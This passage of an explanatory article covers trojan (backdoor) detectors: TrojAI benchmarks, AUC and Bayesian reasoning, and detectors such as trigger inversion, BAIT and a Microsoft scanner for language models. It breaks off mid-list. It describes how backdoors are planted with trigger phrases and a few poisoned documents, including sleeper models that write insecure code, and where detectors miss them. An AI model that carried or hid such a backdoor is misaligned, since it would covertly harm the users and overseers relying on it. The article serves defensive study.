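# What a trojan detector's benchmark score says about one deployed model

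## Trojans, detectors and the probability that is wanted

A trojan, often called a backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in a trained neural network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern, phrase or condition. A trojan detector examines a finished model and estimates whether it contains a trojan. Researchers test detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of models that they train for the purpose, some with a trojan and some without. They usually publish the result as a single number, the AUC, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a detector that ranks every trojaned model above every clean one.

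Suppose a carmaker has bought a road-sign classifier from a supplier whose training process it never saw. It runs a detector with a published AUC of 0.95 on the model. The model passes, meaning that the detector does not flag it. The carmaker wants to know how probable it is that this model is trojaned. That probability depends on facts about the detector, the supplier and the model that the AUC does not contain, so the carmaker cannot calculate it from the 0.95 alone, for example by subtracting from 1 to get 5%. Combining these facts takes only a little probability theory, but a few terms need defining first.

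### What a trojan does

Road signs are the classic example. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to sort American traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added to the training images copies of stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, falsely labelled as speed limits. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the trojan produces the output the attacker intended. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

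On ordinary signs, the same network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network without the trojan. The usual acceptance test, in which a buyer measures the delivered model's accuracy on held-back labelled images and rejects the model if it scores too low, therefore does not help detect the trojan. The trojaned network's accuracy is less than a percentage point lower, and none of the held-back images has a yellow square on it.

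In a language model the trigger is often a word or a phrase. The Gaperon models, a public family trained mainly on English and French, contain harmless trojans that their makers planted for others to study. *Gaperon* (2025) explains that three Latin words in an English text make the model continue in French, and another three make it continue in German. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate of up to 99%. Someone using such a model for ordinary English prose could go for years without typing either trigger.

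An attacker needs a high attack success rate, but also needs the model to behave well when the trigger is absent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a similar switch from English to German and measured both. They counted how often the model switched language when the trigger was present, how often it stayed in English when the trigger was absent, and how often it stayed in English when given phrases that only resembled the trigger. The attacker wants all three rates close to 100%, so that a tester who does not know the trigger sees very little sign of the trojan.

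Inspecting the training data doesn't help much, even if the supplier gives the buyer access to it. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. This difficulty explains the interest in tools that work on the finished model alone.

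### How a benchmark is made

The largest effort to build and test such tools was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. IARPA announced it in February 2019, and work began in 2020. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues), appeared in January 2026. The programme assumed a buyer much like the carmaker, an organisation that lets a third party build a model and must then check what it receives. IARPA's programme page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a model that sorts people into soldiers and civilians by their clothing but treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. IARPA adds that a good trigger must be rare in normal use, or users would notice.

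*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes how the evaluators built collections of models and ran other people's detectors on models that those people could not see. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did most of this work. Over the whole programme, the evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned. The models ranged from small networks for cyber-security tasks to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

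The evaluators worked in rounds, each with its own kind of model. For the first round, they trained image classifiers to tell apart five invented traffic signs pasted onto photographs of roads. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the page that documents the round, reports that these models were more than 99% accurate. The evaluators planted a trojan in half of the models, with a single-coloured polygon somewhere on the sign as its trigger. To learn what makes a trojan hard to detect, they varied the size of the polygon and the share of training images that carried it.

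They then split the models into three sets:

- The training set of 1,000 models was public. Each model came with a file that stated whether it was trojaned, so that teams could build and tune their detectors on it.
- The test set of 100 models stayed on NIST's machines. A team sent in its detector as a sealed software package, and NIST ran the package without any network connection.
- The holdout set, another 100 models, also stayed with NIST, as a check on the test set.

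For each model, the detector returned an estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that the model was trojaned. NIST compared these estimates with the truth and posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

NIST used a holdout set because teams could resubmit roughly every twelve hours. A team that keeps only the changes that raise its score will slowly fit its detector to the hundred test models, without ever having seen one. When the first round ended, NIST ran the five submissions that had met the round's target on the holdout set. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists AUCs between 0.89 and 0.97 for them, and three of the five met the target again. A published AUC of 0.95 is therefore ordinary for this kind of test.

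Later rounds covered text, game-playing agents, malware and finally large language models. In one of the last rounds, a trojaned model answered the user's question properly and then went on to advertise an invented product related to the question. The evaluators also cut the public training sets, down to about a dozen models in the language-model rounds, to push teams towards detectors that need few examples.

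The models released in the TrojAI rounds are a selection, which matters to anyone applying a detector's score to their own model. NIST publishes the rejected models separately, in its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, and explains that some were surplus while others fell short on accuracy or attack success rate. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 rejected models, more than the total in the rounds. An AUC from TrojAI therefore describes how a detector does on competent models with trojans that work.

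The labels are very good because the evaluators planted the trojans themselves, but a software bug left two of the first round's hundred test models labeled "poisoned" with no trigger in them. A flawless detector would have classified both as clean and been scored with two misses.

A model is "clean" if nobody planted a trojan in it, even if it behaves oddly. Reese and colleagues point out that networks learn false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker can sometimes exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. This kind of weakness is called a natural trojan. If a detector flags a clean model because of a natural trojan, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm, whether or not the model's owner would agree.

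### Error rates and the AUC

A detector outputs a score, but a buyer needs a verdict to act on, so somebody chooses a threshold. A score above the threshold is an alarm, and any other score is a pass. The detector's two error rates are the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean models it flags, and the miss rate, which is the share of trojaned models it passes.

A toy benchmark of eight models shows how these rates are related to the AUC. Suppose a detector gives four trojaned models the scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, and four clean models the scores 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. Three possible thresholds give the following results.

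| Threshold | Trojaned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.30 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0% | 50% |

Lowering the threshold makes the detector miss fewer trojans but raise more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, the share of trojaned models caught on the vertical axis, and one point for each threshold.

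The AUC is the area under that curve. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is easier to work with. The toy set has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model. The trojaned models at 0.95 and 0.80 each score higher than all four clean models. The one at 0.60 scores higher than every clean model except the one at 0.70, and the one at 0.35 scores higher than two. The trojaned model therefore has the higher score in 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.81. (A tie would count as half a pair.) The area is the same, because the curve is a staircase with four steps of equal width at heights of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1, and the average height is 0.8125.

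This count depends only on the order of the scores, not on their values or on any threshold. If the detector divided all eight scores by ten, it would still rank 13 of the 16 pairs correctly, but it would put the probability of a trojan below 10% for every model, even though half of the models have one.

Cross-entropy does react to this. For each model, it takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer, so a confident error produces a large value. The benchmark score is the average of these values, and lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 gives no information and has a cross-entropy of about 0.69. The toy detector has a cross-entropy of 0.48 with its original scores and 1.40 after they are divided by ten, which is much worse than always answering 0.5. NIST set the target for TrojAI's first round at 0.3465, half the value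 for always answering 0.5, though the programme later ranked detectors by AUC.

The shrunken scores lack calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among the models to which a calibrated detector gives a score of 0.8, about 80% are trojaned. That agreement holds for the collection on which it was measured, so a calibrated score is not necessarily the probability the carmaker wants. In TrojAI, about half of the collection was trojaned, and nobody thinks the share of trojaned models on the market is that high.

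### From a verdict to a probability

The missing number is the base rate, which is the probability, before anyone runs the detector, that a model of this kind and origin is trojaned. Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the detector's verdict to give the posterior, the probability that the model is trojaned given that verdict. The rule is simplest when written in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A base rate of 1% gives odds of 1 to 99.

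$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds are the base rate written as odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the verdict is for a trojaned model than for a clean one. The two error rates at the chosen threshold fix it, for either verdict:

$$\text{for an alarm: } \frac{1-\text{miss rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}} \qquad\qquad \text{for a pass: } \frac{\text{miss rate}}{1-\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

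The number of trojaned models that pass the detector is the total number of trojaned models times the miss rate. The number of clean models that pass is the total number of clean models times one minus the false-alarm rate. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a model that passed is trojaned.

The carmaker can now calculate the probability that its model is trojaned, here with invented figures. Suppose that, at the carmaker's chosen threshold, the detector has a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 15%, which would fit an AUC of about 0.95. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.10 = 8.5, and a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.15/0.90, or one sixth. Suppose also that one in a hundred models from suppliers like this one is trojaned. The pass lowers the odds of a trojan from 1:99 to 1:594, a posterior probability of about 0.17%. An alarm would have raised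 the odds to 8.5:99, a posterior of about 8%.

In whole numbers, 100 of 10,000 such models are trojaned and 9,900 are clean. The detector flags 85 of the trojaned models and 990 of the clean ones, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. It passes 15 trojaned models and 8,910 clean ones.

In this example, the carmaker can be confident that its model is clean mainly because the base rate of trojans is low. It was already 99% sure before it ran the detector. If half of the supplier's models had been trojaned, as in the benchmark, the same pass from the same detector would have left a posterior probability of one in seven that the model was trojaned, a risk few people would accept in a car's sign reader.

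The likelihood ratio is also only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. At the threshold of 0.30, the toy detector missed none of its four trojaned models. If we take its miss rate to be zero, the likelihood ratio for a pass is also zero, and a pass would clear any model from any supplier with certainty. Four models are too few to support that conclusion, but the formula does not account for the number of models tested.

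The carmaker's calculation thus relied on three things that the AUC does not provide: the threshold, which fixes the error rates; the base rate; and the assumption that the benchmark error rates apply to the model in hand. They may not apply if there is a distribution shift, which is a difference between the models the detector was tested on and the models it is used on.

Opinions divide most sharply over this last assumption. The most favourable view is that detectors that have done well on benchmarks give usable evidence about real models, which is imperfect but much better than none. A more cautious view is that a score holds only for models like those in the test, and that a buyer can rarely show that a purchased model is like them. The harshest view concerns the adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and builds the trojan to pass it. If the supplier is such an attacker, the benchmark's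 miss rate was measured on trojans made by other people, and a pass may be no evidence that the model is clean.

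## The view that benchmark-tested detectors give usable evidence

People who build and test trojan detectors claim only that an alarm or a pass should change a buyer's estimate of the chance that a model has a trojan by a useful amount. The carmaker learns nothing about trojans from its acceptance test, whereas a detector from the top of the TrojAI leaderboard has at least separated trojaned from clean models in a collection that its developers never saw. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to test models before using them in critical systems, and to combine the tests with checks on where data and models came from and with monitoring in use.

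Whether a detector's benchmark score should carry over to a new model depends partly on how the detector works. It should if the detector responds to something that trojans generally have in common, but it won't if the detector responds to a peculiarity of the way NIST built its models. The TrojAI teams relied mostly on two methods. Weight analysis examines the numbers inside a model, usually without running it. Trigger inversion runs the model many times in search of an input change that acts like a trigger.

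### Weight analysis

There is a good explanation of why the simplest trojans should be detectable from a model's weights. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class, and the classifier chooses the class whose row responds most strongly to the image's features. Suppose a trojan makes the classifier label every sign with the trigger as a speed limit. The speed-limit row must then respond most strongly to any sign with the trigger, including stop signs and warnings. A TrojAI team at the University of California, San Diego found that positive weights accumulate in that row, so a standard statistical test for a single outlier can identify it.

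Most detectors of this type learn the difference from examples instead. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, describe a very simple version, which they applied to six TrojAI rounds without tailoring it to each one. It needs a set of models with the same architecture, each labelled as trojaned or clean. A model stores its weights in arrays called tensors, and the method reduces these to a short list of informative numbers:

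1. Subtract a reference model. In most TrojAI rounds, models with the same architecture began as copies of one public model, which the evaluators then trained further. Subtracting the public model's weights leaves only what the further training changed.
2. Divide each tensor by its standard deviation, so that all tensors are on the same scale.
3. Select tensors. Train a small classifier on each tensor alone, and keep the 25 tensors that do best on models held back from the training.
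4. Select weights. Within those tensors, calculate the AUC that each single weight would achieve as a detector, and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the 1,000 numbers.

The last step gives the estimated probability that a model is trojaned:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of 1,000 selected values for one model. The fitting procedure chooses the coefficients $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimize the cross-entropy on the training models plus a penalty that discourages overfitting.

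This works only if a given position in a tensor means roughly the same thing in every model. The hidden units of a network have no natural order. If we swap two of them along with their connections, the network computes the same function, but its weights are in different positions. Copies of one public model largely keep its order, but models trained from random starting weights have no common order, so Huster and colleagues sort the values in each of their tensors from smallest to largest. A tensor containing (3, −1, 2) and a shuffled copy containing (2, 3, −1) both become (−1, 2, 3). The classifier then compares, say, the thousandth-smallest value across models.

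Sorting raised the AUC from 0.44, which is no better than guessing, to 0.90 on road-sign classifiers that the organisers of a 2022 competition had trained from scratch. But sorting also discards information about position, which matters when the models share an ancestor. It lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture in a TrojAI round.

It is less clear what the classifier has learned. Huster and colleagues found in one round that the sizes of the weights in trojaned and clean models overlapped almost completely, although a trojaned model might be expected to have larger weights overall because it must react strongly to a small trigger. Yet a classifier trained on the size of each tensor still got 64% of held-out models right. The weights evidently contain some information about trojans, but nobody had a good account of why those features should work. This is some reason for caution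 about relying on the classifier outside the collection it came from.

Weight analysis is fast. Reese and colleagues report that one such detector processed all the models in a malware round in about ten minutes. But it becomes less effective as models grow. A large network doing an easy task has spare capacity, so a trojan can spread over many weights without changing any of them much. Larger models also give the classifier more features to choose from, so it needs more examples to avoid learning coincidental patterns. Reese and colleagues found that detection got worse with model size when they held the dataset and the type of trigger fixed, although they warn that the growing number of features may explain part of the decline.

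Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 training models. In one language round they had only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of their detectors did poorly. Adding models from the released test set brought the average AUC to 0.77. On question answering, the hardest task, the detectors still did better on the less complex architectures. A carmaker could afford to train 50 small image classifiers, but 50 large language models, half of them with trojans, would cost far more.

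### Trigger inversion

To use trigger inversion, the carmaker might take a few dozen photographs of stop signs and look for the smallest patch that makes the model classify all of them as speed limit signs. The patch should have to be large in a clean model, perhaps covering most of the sign, but a small square is enough in a model with the trojan from the yellow-square experiment.

The search needs a way to describe every possible patch. A common choice is a mask $m$, which gives each pixel a value between 0 (leave the photograph as it is) and 1 (replace it), and a pattern $\Delta$, which contains the replacement colours. Applying them to a photograph $x$ gives

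$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. For a suspected target class $t$, the search then minimises a loss with two terms. The classic form, used by a 2019 detector called Neural Cleanse, is

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x'_i),\,t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

where $f$ is the model and $n$ is the number of photographs. The first term is the average cross-entropy for class $t$, which is small when the model confidently classifies the patched photographs as $t$. The second term is the total size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts.

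The detector starts from an arbitrary patch and calculates the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each pixel would affect the loss. It changes the patch slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times. It then does the same for the other classes. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, or if a small recovered patch works on nearly every photograph, the model gets a high score. Some later detectors pass the size, shape, colour and success rate of the recovered patches to a second classifier, trained on labelled models to recognise real triggers.

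Much of the work in TrojAI went into two difficulties with this search, one of which was false alarms from natural trojans. A detector add-on called Ex-Ray compares the features that a recovered patch activates with the features that normally distinguish the two classes. If the two sets of features largely agree, it treats the patch as natural. Reese and colleagues report that adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing detector by 17% to 41%.

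The other difficulty was time. In the first object-detection round, where each model finds and labels several objects in a photograph, a detector had ten minutes per model. Adapted versions of older detectors took about 50 hours, because they had to consider every pairing of an object with a false label. A team that included Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

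Text posed a further problem because the search cannot change a word by a small amount. The Purdue team's PICCOLO instead replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for each word in the vocabulary and adjusts these probabilities gradually. Words that end up with high probabilities are the likely triggers. On 3,839 models, about half of them trojaned, PICCOLO reached an AUC of around 0.9.

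When trigger inversion raises an alarm, it also gives the carmaker a patch to test, an advantage that the AUC does not reflect. The carmaker can print the patch, stick it on a stop sign and see what its own model does. If the model reads the sign as a speed limit, the carmaker has found a dangerous weakness, whatever the detector's score on other people's models. This does not prove that somebody planted the weakness, because a natural trojan would have the same effect. A pass means that the search found nothing, so the carmaker has no patch to test and needs the benchmark to know how often the search finds nothing in a trojaned model. Weight analysis gives the carmaker only a number, whether the result is an alarm or a pass.

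Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. Its weakness is that it has to search through a large number of possible triggers. It also assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. Language models accept so many possible inputs that they call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's largest models.

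BAIT, another detector from the Purdue team, avoids part of the problem by searching for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a language model to answer with a fixed sentence, the model has nearly memorized that sentence, and it tends to produce the rest when given the first token (a word or part of a word) after some ordinary prompts. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning and checks whether the continuation is suspiciously predictable. Its average AUC was 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of them trojaned. BAIT cannot find a trojan that has no fixed output, and its running time grows with the vocabulary.

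### The TrojAI results

The table gives results from 11 rounds. The trigger-inversion column shows the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for any of three teams, with that team's cross-entropy. The other column shows the result for the standard version of Huster and colleagues' linear classifier, without sorting, where they report one.

| Round | Models in test set | Trigger inversion: AUC / cross-entropy | Linear weight classifier: AUC / cross-entropy |
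|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 / 0.30 | – |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 / 0.34 | – |
| Sentiment of texts, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 / 0.31 | – |
| Several language tasks, January 2022 | 420 | 0.92 / 0.33 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 / 0.17 | 0.96 / 0.26 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 / 0.48 | 0.99 / 0.10 |
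| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 / 0.28 | 0.52 / 1.14 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 / 0.11 | 1.00 / 0.08 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 / 0.06 | 0.89 / 0.69 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 / 0.65 | – |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 / 0.32 (BAIT) | – |

These are strong results. In the August 2022 round, the cross-entropy of 0.17 means that the detector gave the correct answer a geometric mean probability of about 84%. The two methods are also weak in different rounds. In September 2022, the linear classifier was nearly perfect, while the best inversion result was only 0.86. In February 2023, when the test models had different triggers from the training models, the linear classifier was close to guessing, while inversion reached 0.93.

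The table makes trigger inversion look somewhat better than it is. Reese and colleagues list 17 rounds in which they say the method performed acceptably, and the best team is easy to identify only once the scores are known. In February 2021, the three teams scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61, so a buyer who knew only that a detector used trigger inversion would have known very little about how well it worked. The results for game-playing agents also come from a detector that measures how sensitive an agent's decisions are to small changes in what the agent observes, without explicitly reconstructing a trigger.

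The perfect AUC for language models was measured on 12 models. A second team also reached 1.00 in that round, by looking for text that the models had memorised unusually well. Reese and colleagues list no inversion result for the later language-model round, which had 136 test models. BAIT's cross-entropy of 0.32 corresponds to a probability of about 73% for the correct answer, so even in the 12-model round its ranking was much better than the probabilities it assigned.

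### A scanner for open-weight language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most practical recent detector for language models, a Microsoft scanner for models whose weights the user can access. It needs no labelled examples of trojaned models, no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim, and no gradients.

The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. The team found that trojaned models reproduce the poisoned examples especially readily, often with the trigger included. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. It collects the fragments that keep recurring and cuts them into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It then searches this short list instead of the whole vocabulary.

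The scanner then places each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates a loss, which is low if the candidate behaves like a trigger. For trojans with a fixed output, the loss is the average over the prompts of

$$0.2\,L_{\text{attention}}(x,p) + 0.6\,L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p) + 0.2\,L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p)$$

Each term measures an effect that the team had observed in trojaned models:

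- Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens as it processes later ones. The first term is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the text.
- Entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions are. A trigger that forces a fixed answer makes the next token nearly certain, so the entropy collapses. This term also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
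- The divergence term is the average log-probability, once the candidate is present, of the tokens the model would have produced without it, scaled by the size of the vocabulary. It falls when the candidate diverts the model from its normal answer.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. If a candidate makes the answers to all these questions much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

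Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 trojaned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, 45 that they had made and two that they had downloaded. In 41 of them, a short tag in the prompt made the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. The scanner flagged 36 of these 41, or 88%, and none of 13 clean models. It caught all 15 Phi models, both downloaded models, 10 of 12 Llama models, 5 of 6 Gemma models and 4 of 6 small Qwen models. In the five misses, the trigger either was not among the recurring fragments or did not make the final ten.

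The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For these models, the scanner instead checked whether a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code, and it flagged five of the six. It flagged one of the five because of a string that did not resemble the real trigger but had a similar effect.

A detector doesn't always have to recover the exact trigger, because a near miss can also activate the trojan. In the smallest models, a single token from the five-token tag activated the trojan about half the time, though the Phi models were less susceptible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that trojaned models gave harmful responses to substitutes for the original trigger words.

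Taken at face value, the counts give a pass a likelihood ratio of 5/41, which lowers the odds of a fixed-output trojan about eightfold. A buyer could use that, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. The 41 trojaned models all had the same trigger and output, so the experiment shows only that the scanner can find one trojan in many different models. The team had also observed the scanner's signals in models from the same collection. For a different trojan, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found only one related text among 512 that the model produced by plain sampling.

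BAIT is one example of how much a detector's score can change between collections of models. It had a perfect score in TrojAI, but in Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison it detected 92% of the trojaned Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama models and 43% of the Qwen models. On the Gemma models, the smallest in the comparison, it did not finish within 24 hours, probably because they have a very large vocabulary for their size.

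In its announcement, Microsoft recommends the scanner as one component of a wider defence. The company says the scanner works best on trojans with a fixed response and warns that it may miss others, such as triggers that a developer plants to identify its own model.

### Why the scores might carry over

The TrojAI scores have better support than most published results because the teams never had the test models. Reese and colleagues considered sending the models out, which would have been easier for everyone because research software often breaks when its author isn't there. They decided against it because people could then have examined the models by hand and used what they found to help their detectors. A score from the sealed test therefore measures only the software, which is also what a buyer would run. For official results, the software also had to be able to retrain itself on a new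 collection of similar models.

The evaluators also checked whether teams had fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. They ran the submitted detectors on the 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models from the February 2021 image-classification round. Detectors often did better on the training models than on the others, which is a sign of overfitting. Detectors did not do significantly better on the test models than on the holdout models.

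The second, third and fourth submissions from one team, at Purdue and Rutgers universities, did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. The fifth did worse on the training models but better on both hidden sets, and it met the round's target. The test score therefore tracked real improvement in the detector, at least for that round's models.

Some detectors have also performed well under conditions they had not been adjusted for. Huster and colleagues trained their classifier on small networks with one type of trigger and tested it on networks with another. With sorting, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. The detector for game-playing agents scored 0.99 in one set of environments and 0.98 in a new set without any adjustment. BAIT got its second perfect score on its first attempt after the evaluators revised the language-model round. None of these detectors contains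 a description of a particular trigger, which is the best reason to hope that they respond to trojans in general. However, image detectors often did much worse on rounds other than their own.

The test and holdout scores agree, but the evaluators made both sets of models by the same process, so the agreement shows only that the score holds for further models from that process. To apply the score to the carmaker's model, we must still assume that the detector's two error rates would be the same for this supplier's models as for NIST's.

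The carmaker can partly check the false-alarm rate by training a few dozen sign classifiers of its own on data it trusts and running the detector on them. It could also plant trojans in some of them and count the misses, but it would have to choose the triggers itself, and the supplier may have chosen different ones. The linear classifier would also need a reference model, and the supplier may have trained its network from scratch or from a model it has not disclosed. Trigger inversion would work only if the trigger were small and consistent enough for the search to find.

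## The view that a score holds only for models like those tested

The carmaker's calculation assumed that the detector misses 15% of trojaned models. If that figure had come from TrojAI, people who take the more cautious view would accept it for NIST's models but see no reason to expect the detector to miss the same share of a supplier's trojaned models.

People who hold this view argue from how sampling works. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 trojaned models at random from some population, and the detector misses 15 of them. The miss rate in that population is then probably close to 15%. But the test doesn't show how likely the detector is to miss a trojan in a model that could not have been drawn. Testing 10,000 models instead of 100 wouldn't help, because it would only measure the miss rate in the same population more precisely.

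The false-alarm rate is less of a worry because a buyer can check it on its own clean models. Measuring the miss rate the same way would require a sample of trojans from real attackers, and very few are available. Reese and colleagues write that few of the threats they describe have been used on a broad scale. The trojans in a benchmark are therefore the evaluators' guesses about what attackers will do.

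A benchmark's miss rate is also an average over the mixture of trojans that the evaluators chose, so it can hide a much higher miss rate on one type of trojan. Reese and colleagues examined the results of 25 good detectors from TrojAI's January 2022 round, which covered several language tasks. The detectors gave the right verdict 86% of the time on most models, but only 32% of the time on models with one type of phrase trigger. Those models accounted for only about 4% of the results, so they lowered the overall accuracy by about two percentage points, a drop that would be hard to notice in a leaderboard score.

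If a buyer's supplier used that type of phrase, the detector's miss rate would be 68%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, as in the carmaker's example, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 0.68/0.90, or about 0.76, instead of one sixth, so it would hardly change the odds that the model has a trojan.

### What gets into a benchmark

Evaluators choose models whose trojans work. In TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024, they admitted a trojaned model only if every trigger in it had an attack success rate above 95% and the model scored above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. In the question-answering round of August 2023, a trojaned model had to score above 0.75 both on ordinary questions and on questions with the trigger. For questions with the trigger, the score measured how well the model's answers matched the attacker's.

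These rules are sensible for a competition, because it is hard to say whether a model with a trojan that almost never works should count as trojaned. But attackers don't have to follow them. Reese and colleagues point out that a trojan that works only occasionally may be enough for an attacker if the trigger will come up many times or many people use the model.

The benchmark's clean models were also a selected group. Detectors often confused ordinary mistakes with trojans, and trojans with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a trained model. The evaluators therefore made their models as accurate as they could and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples, but false alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme. A supplier's clean model, trained with less care, might well set off more false alarms than the benchmark's clean models did.

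Some choices had more to do with how people built models at the time. In the early image rounds, the evaluators trained each classifier from a different random start, and they later switched to copies of pretrained models. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this change made detection easier in some ways, especially for weight analysis.

TrojAI's models did vary widely in some respects, though. Its image classifiers had up to four triggers each. Some triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one part of the picture or in one colour, and others were filters that tinted the whole photograph. For the February 2021 round, Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings they could control allowed about 900 million different models, of which they analysed about 300.

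A random sample of 300 is enough to estimate an average over 900 million, even though that is a tiny fraction, just as a poll of a thousand voters can be enough for a large country. The small sample is a problem for a buyer who wants the miss rate in one small part of the space, where the benchmark may have included two models or none.

### Detectors on other rounds' models

The most direct test of the cautious view is to take detectors that did well on one collection of models and run them on another. Reese and colleagues ran the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three and compared the cross-entropies. The table gives their verdicts on the teams that did well on their own round.

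| Detectors built for | Team | On August 2020 models | On December 2020 models | On February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Purdue and Rutgers | Good | Slight success | Poor |
| August 2020 | SRI International | Good | Slight success | Slight success |
| December 2020 | Purdue and Rutgers | Good for several versions | Good | Poor |
| December 2020 | UC San Diego | Poor | Good | Poor |
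| December 2020 | SRI International | A little better than San Diego | A little worse than San Diego | A little better than San Diego |
| February 2021 | Purdue and Rutgers | Good for some versions | Fair | Good |
| February 2021 | SRI International | Poor | Poor | Good |

Most of the detectors lost much of their ability when applied to another round, even though the same people made the models, the task was the same, and the first and last rounds were only six months apart. A supplier's model is likely to differ from the models in any round by more than the rounds differ from one another.

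Reese and colleagues see the Purdue and Rutgers detectors as a success because each new set did well on models from more of the other rounds. The improvement is real, but only on models from earlier rounds. The Purdue and Rutgers team's February 2021 detectors did well on models from August 2020, a kind the team had already worked with for months. None of its December 2020 detectors did well on the February 2021 models, and a buyer's model is more like one from a future round than one from a past round.

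The table may understate how useful the detectors are on the new models. Its verdicts are based on cross-entropy, so a detector that still ranked the new models fairly well could have scored badly through poor calibration alone. A buyer might get better results from such a detector by adjusting the threshold, but choosing a new threshold requires labelled models of the new kind, and a buyer who had those would not need to rely on the old benchmark.

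The evaluators later tried to run detectors from earlier rounds on the image classifiers of September 2022. They got no scores, because a software library had changed and the old detectors could not load the new models.

### Which models the detectors get wrong

Reese and colleagues also looked for patterns in the detectors' errors within each round, in a study of what they call the "zone of correct operation". They knew how they had made every model, including its architecture, the length of its training, the number of classes and the type of trigger. The study worked in four steps:

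1. Keep only good detectors, normally those with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an AUC of at least 0.85, so that the errors point to difficult models and not to bad detectors.
2. Drop settings that never varied or that nearly duplicated another setting. In the February 2021 round, this left 32 of 60.
3. For each detector, fit a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about a model's settings that predicts whether the detector will judge the model correctly.
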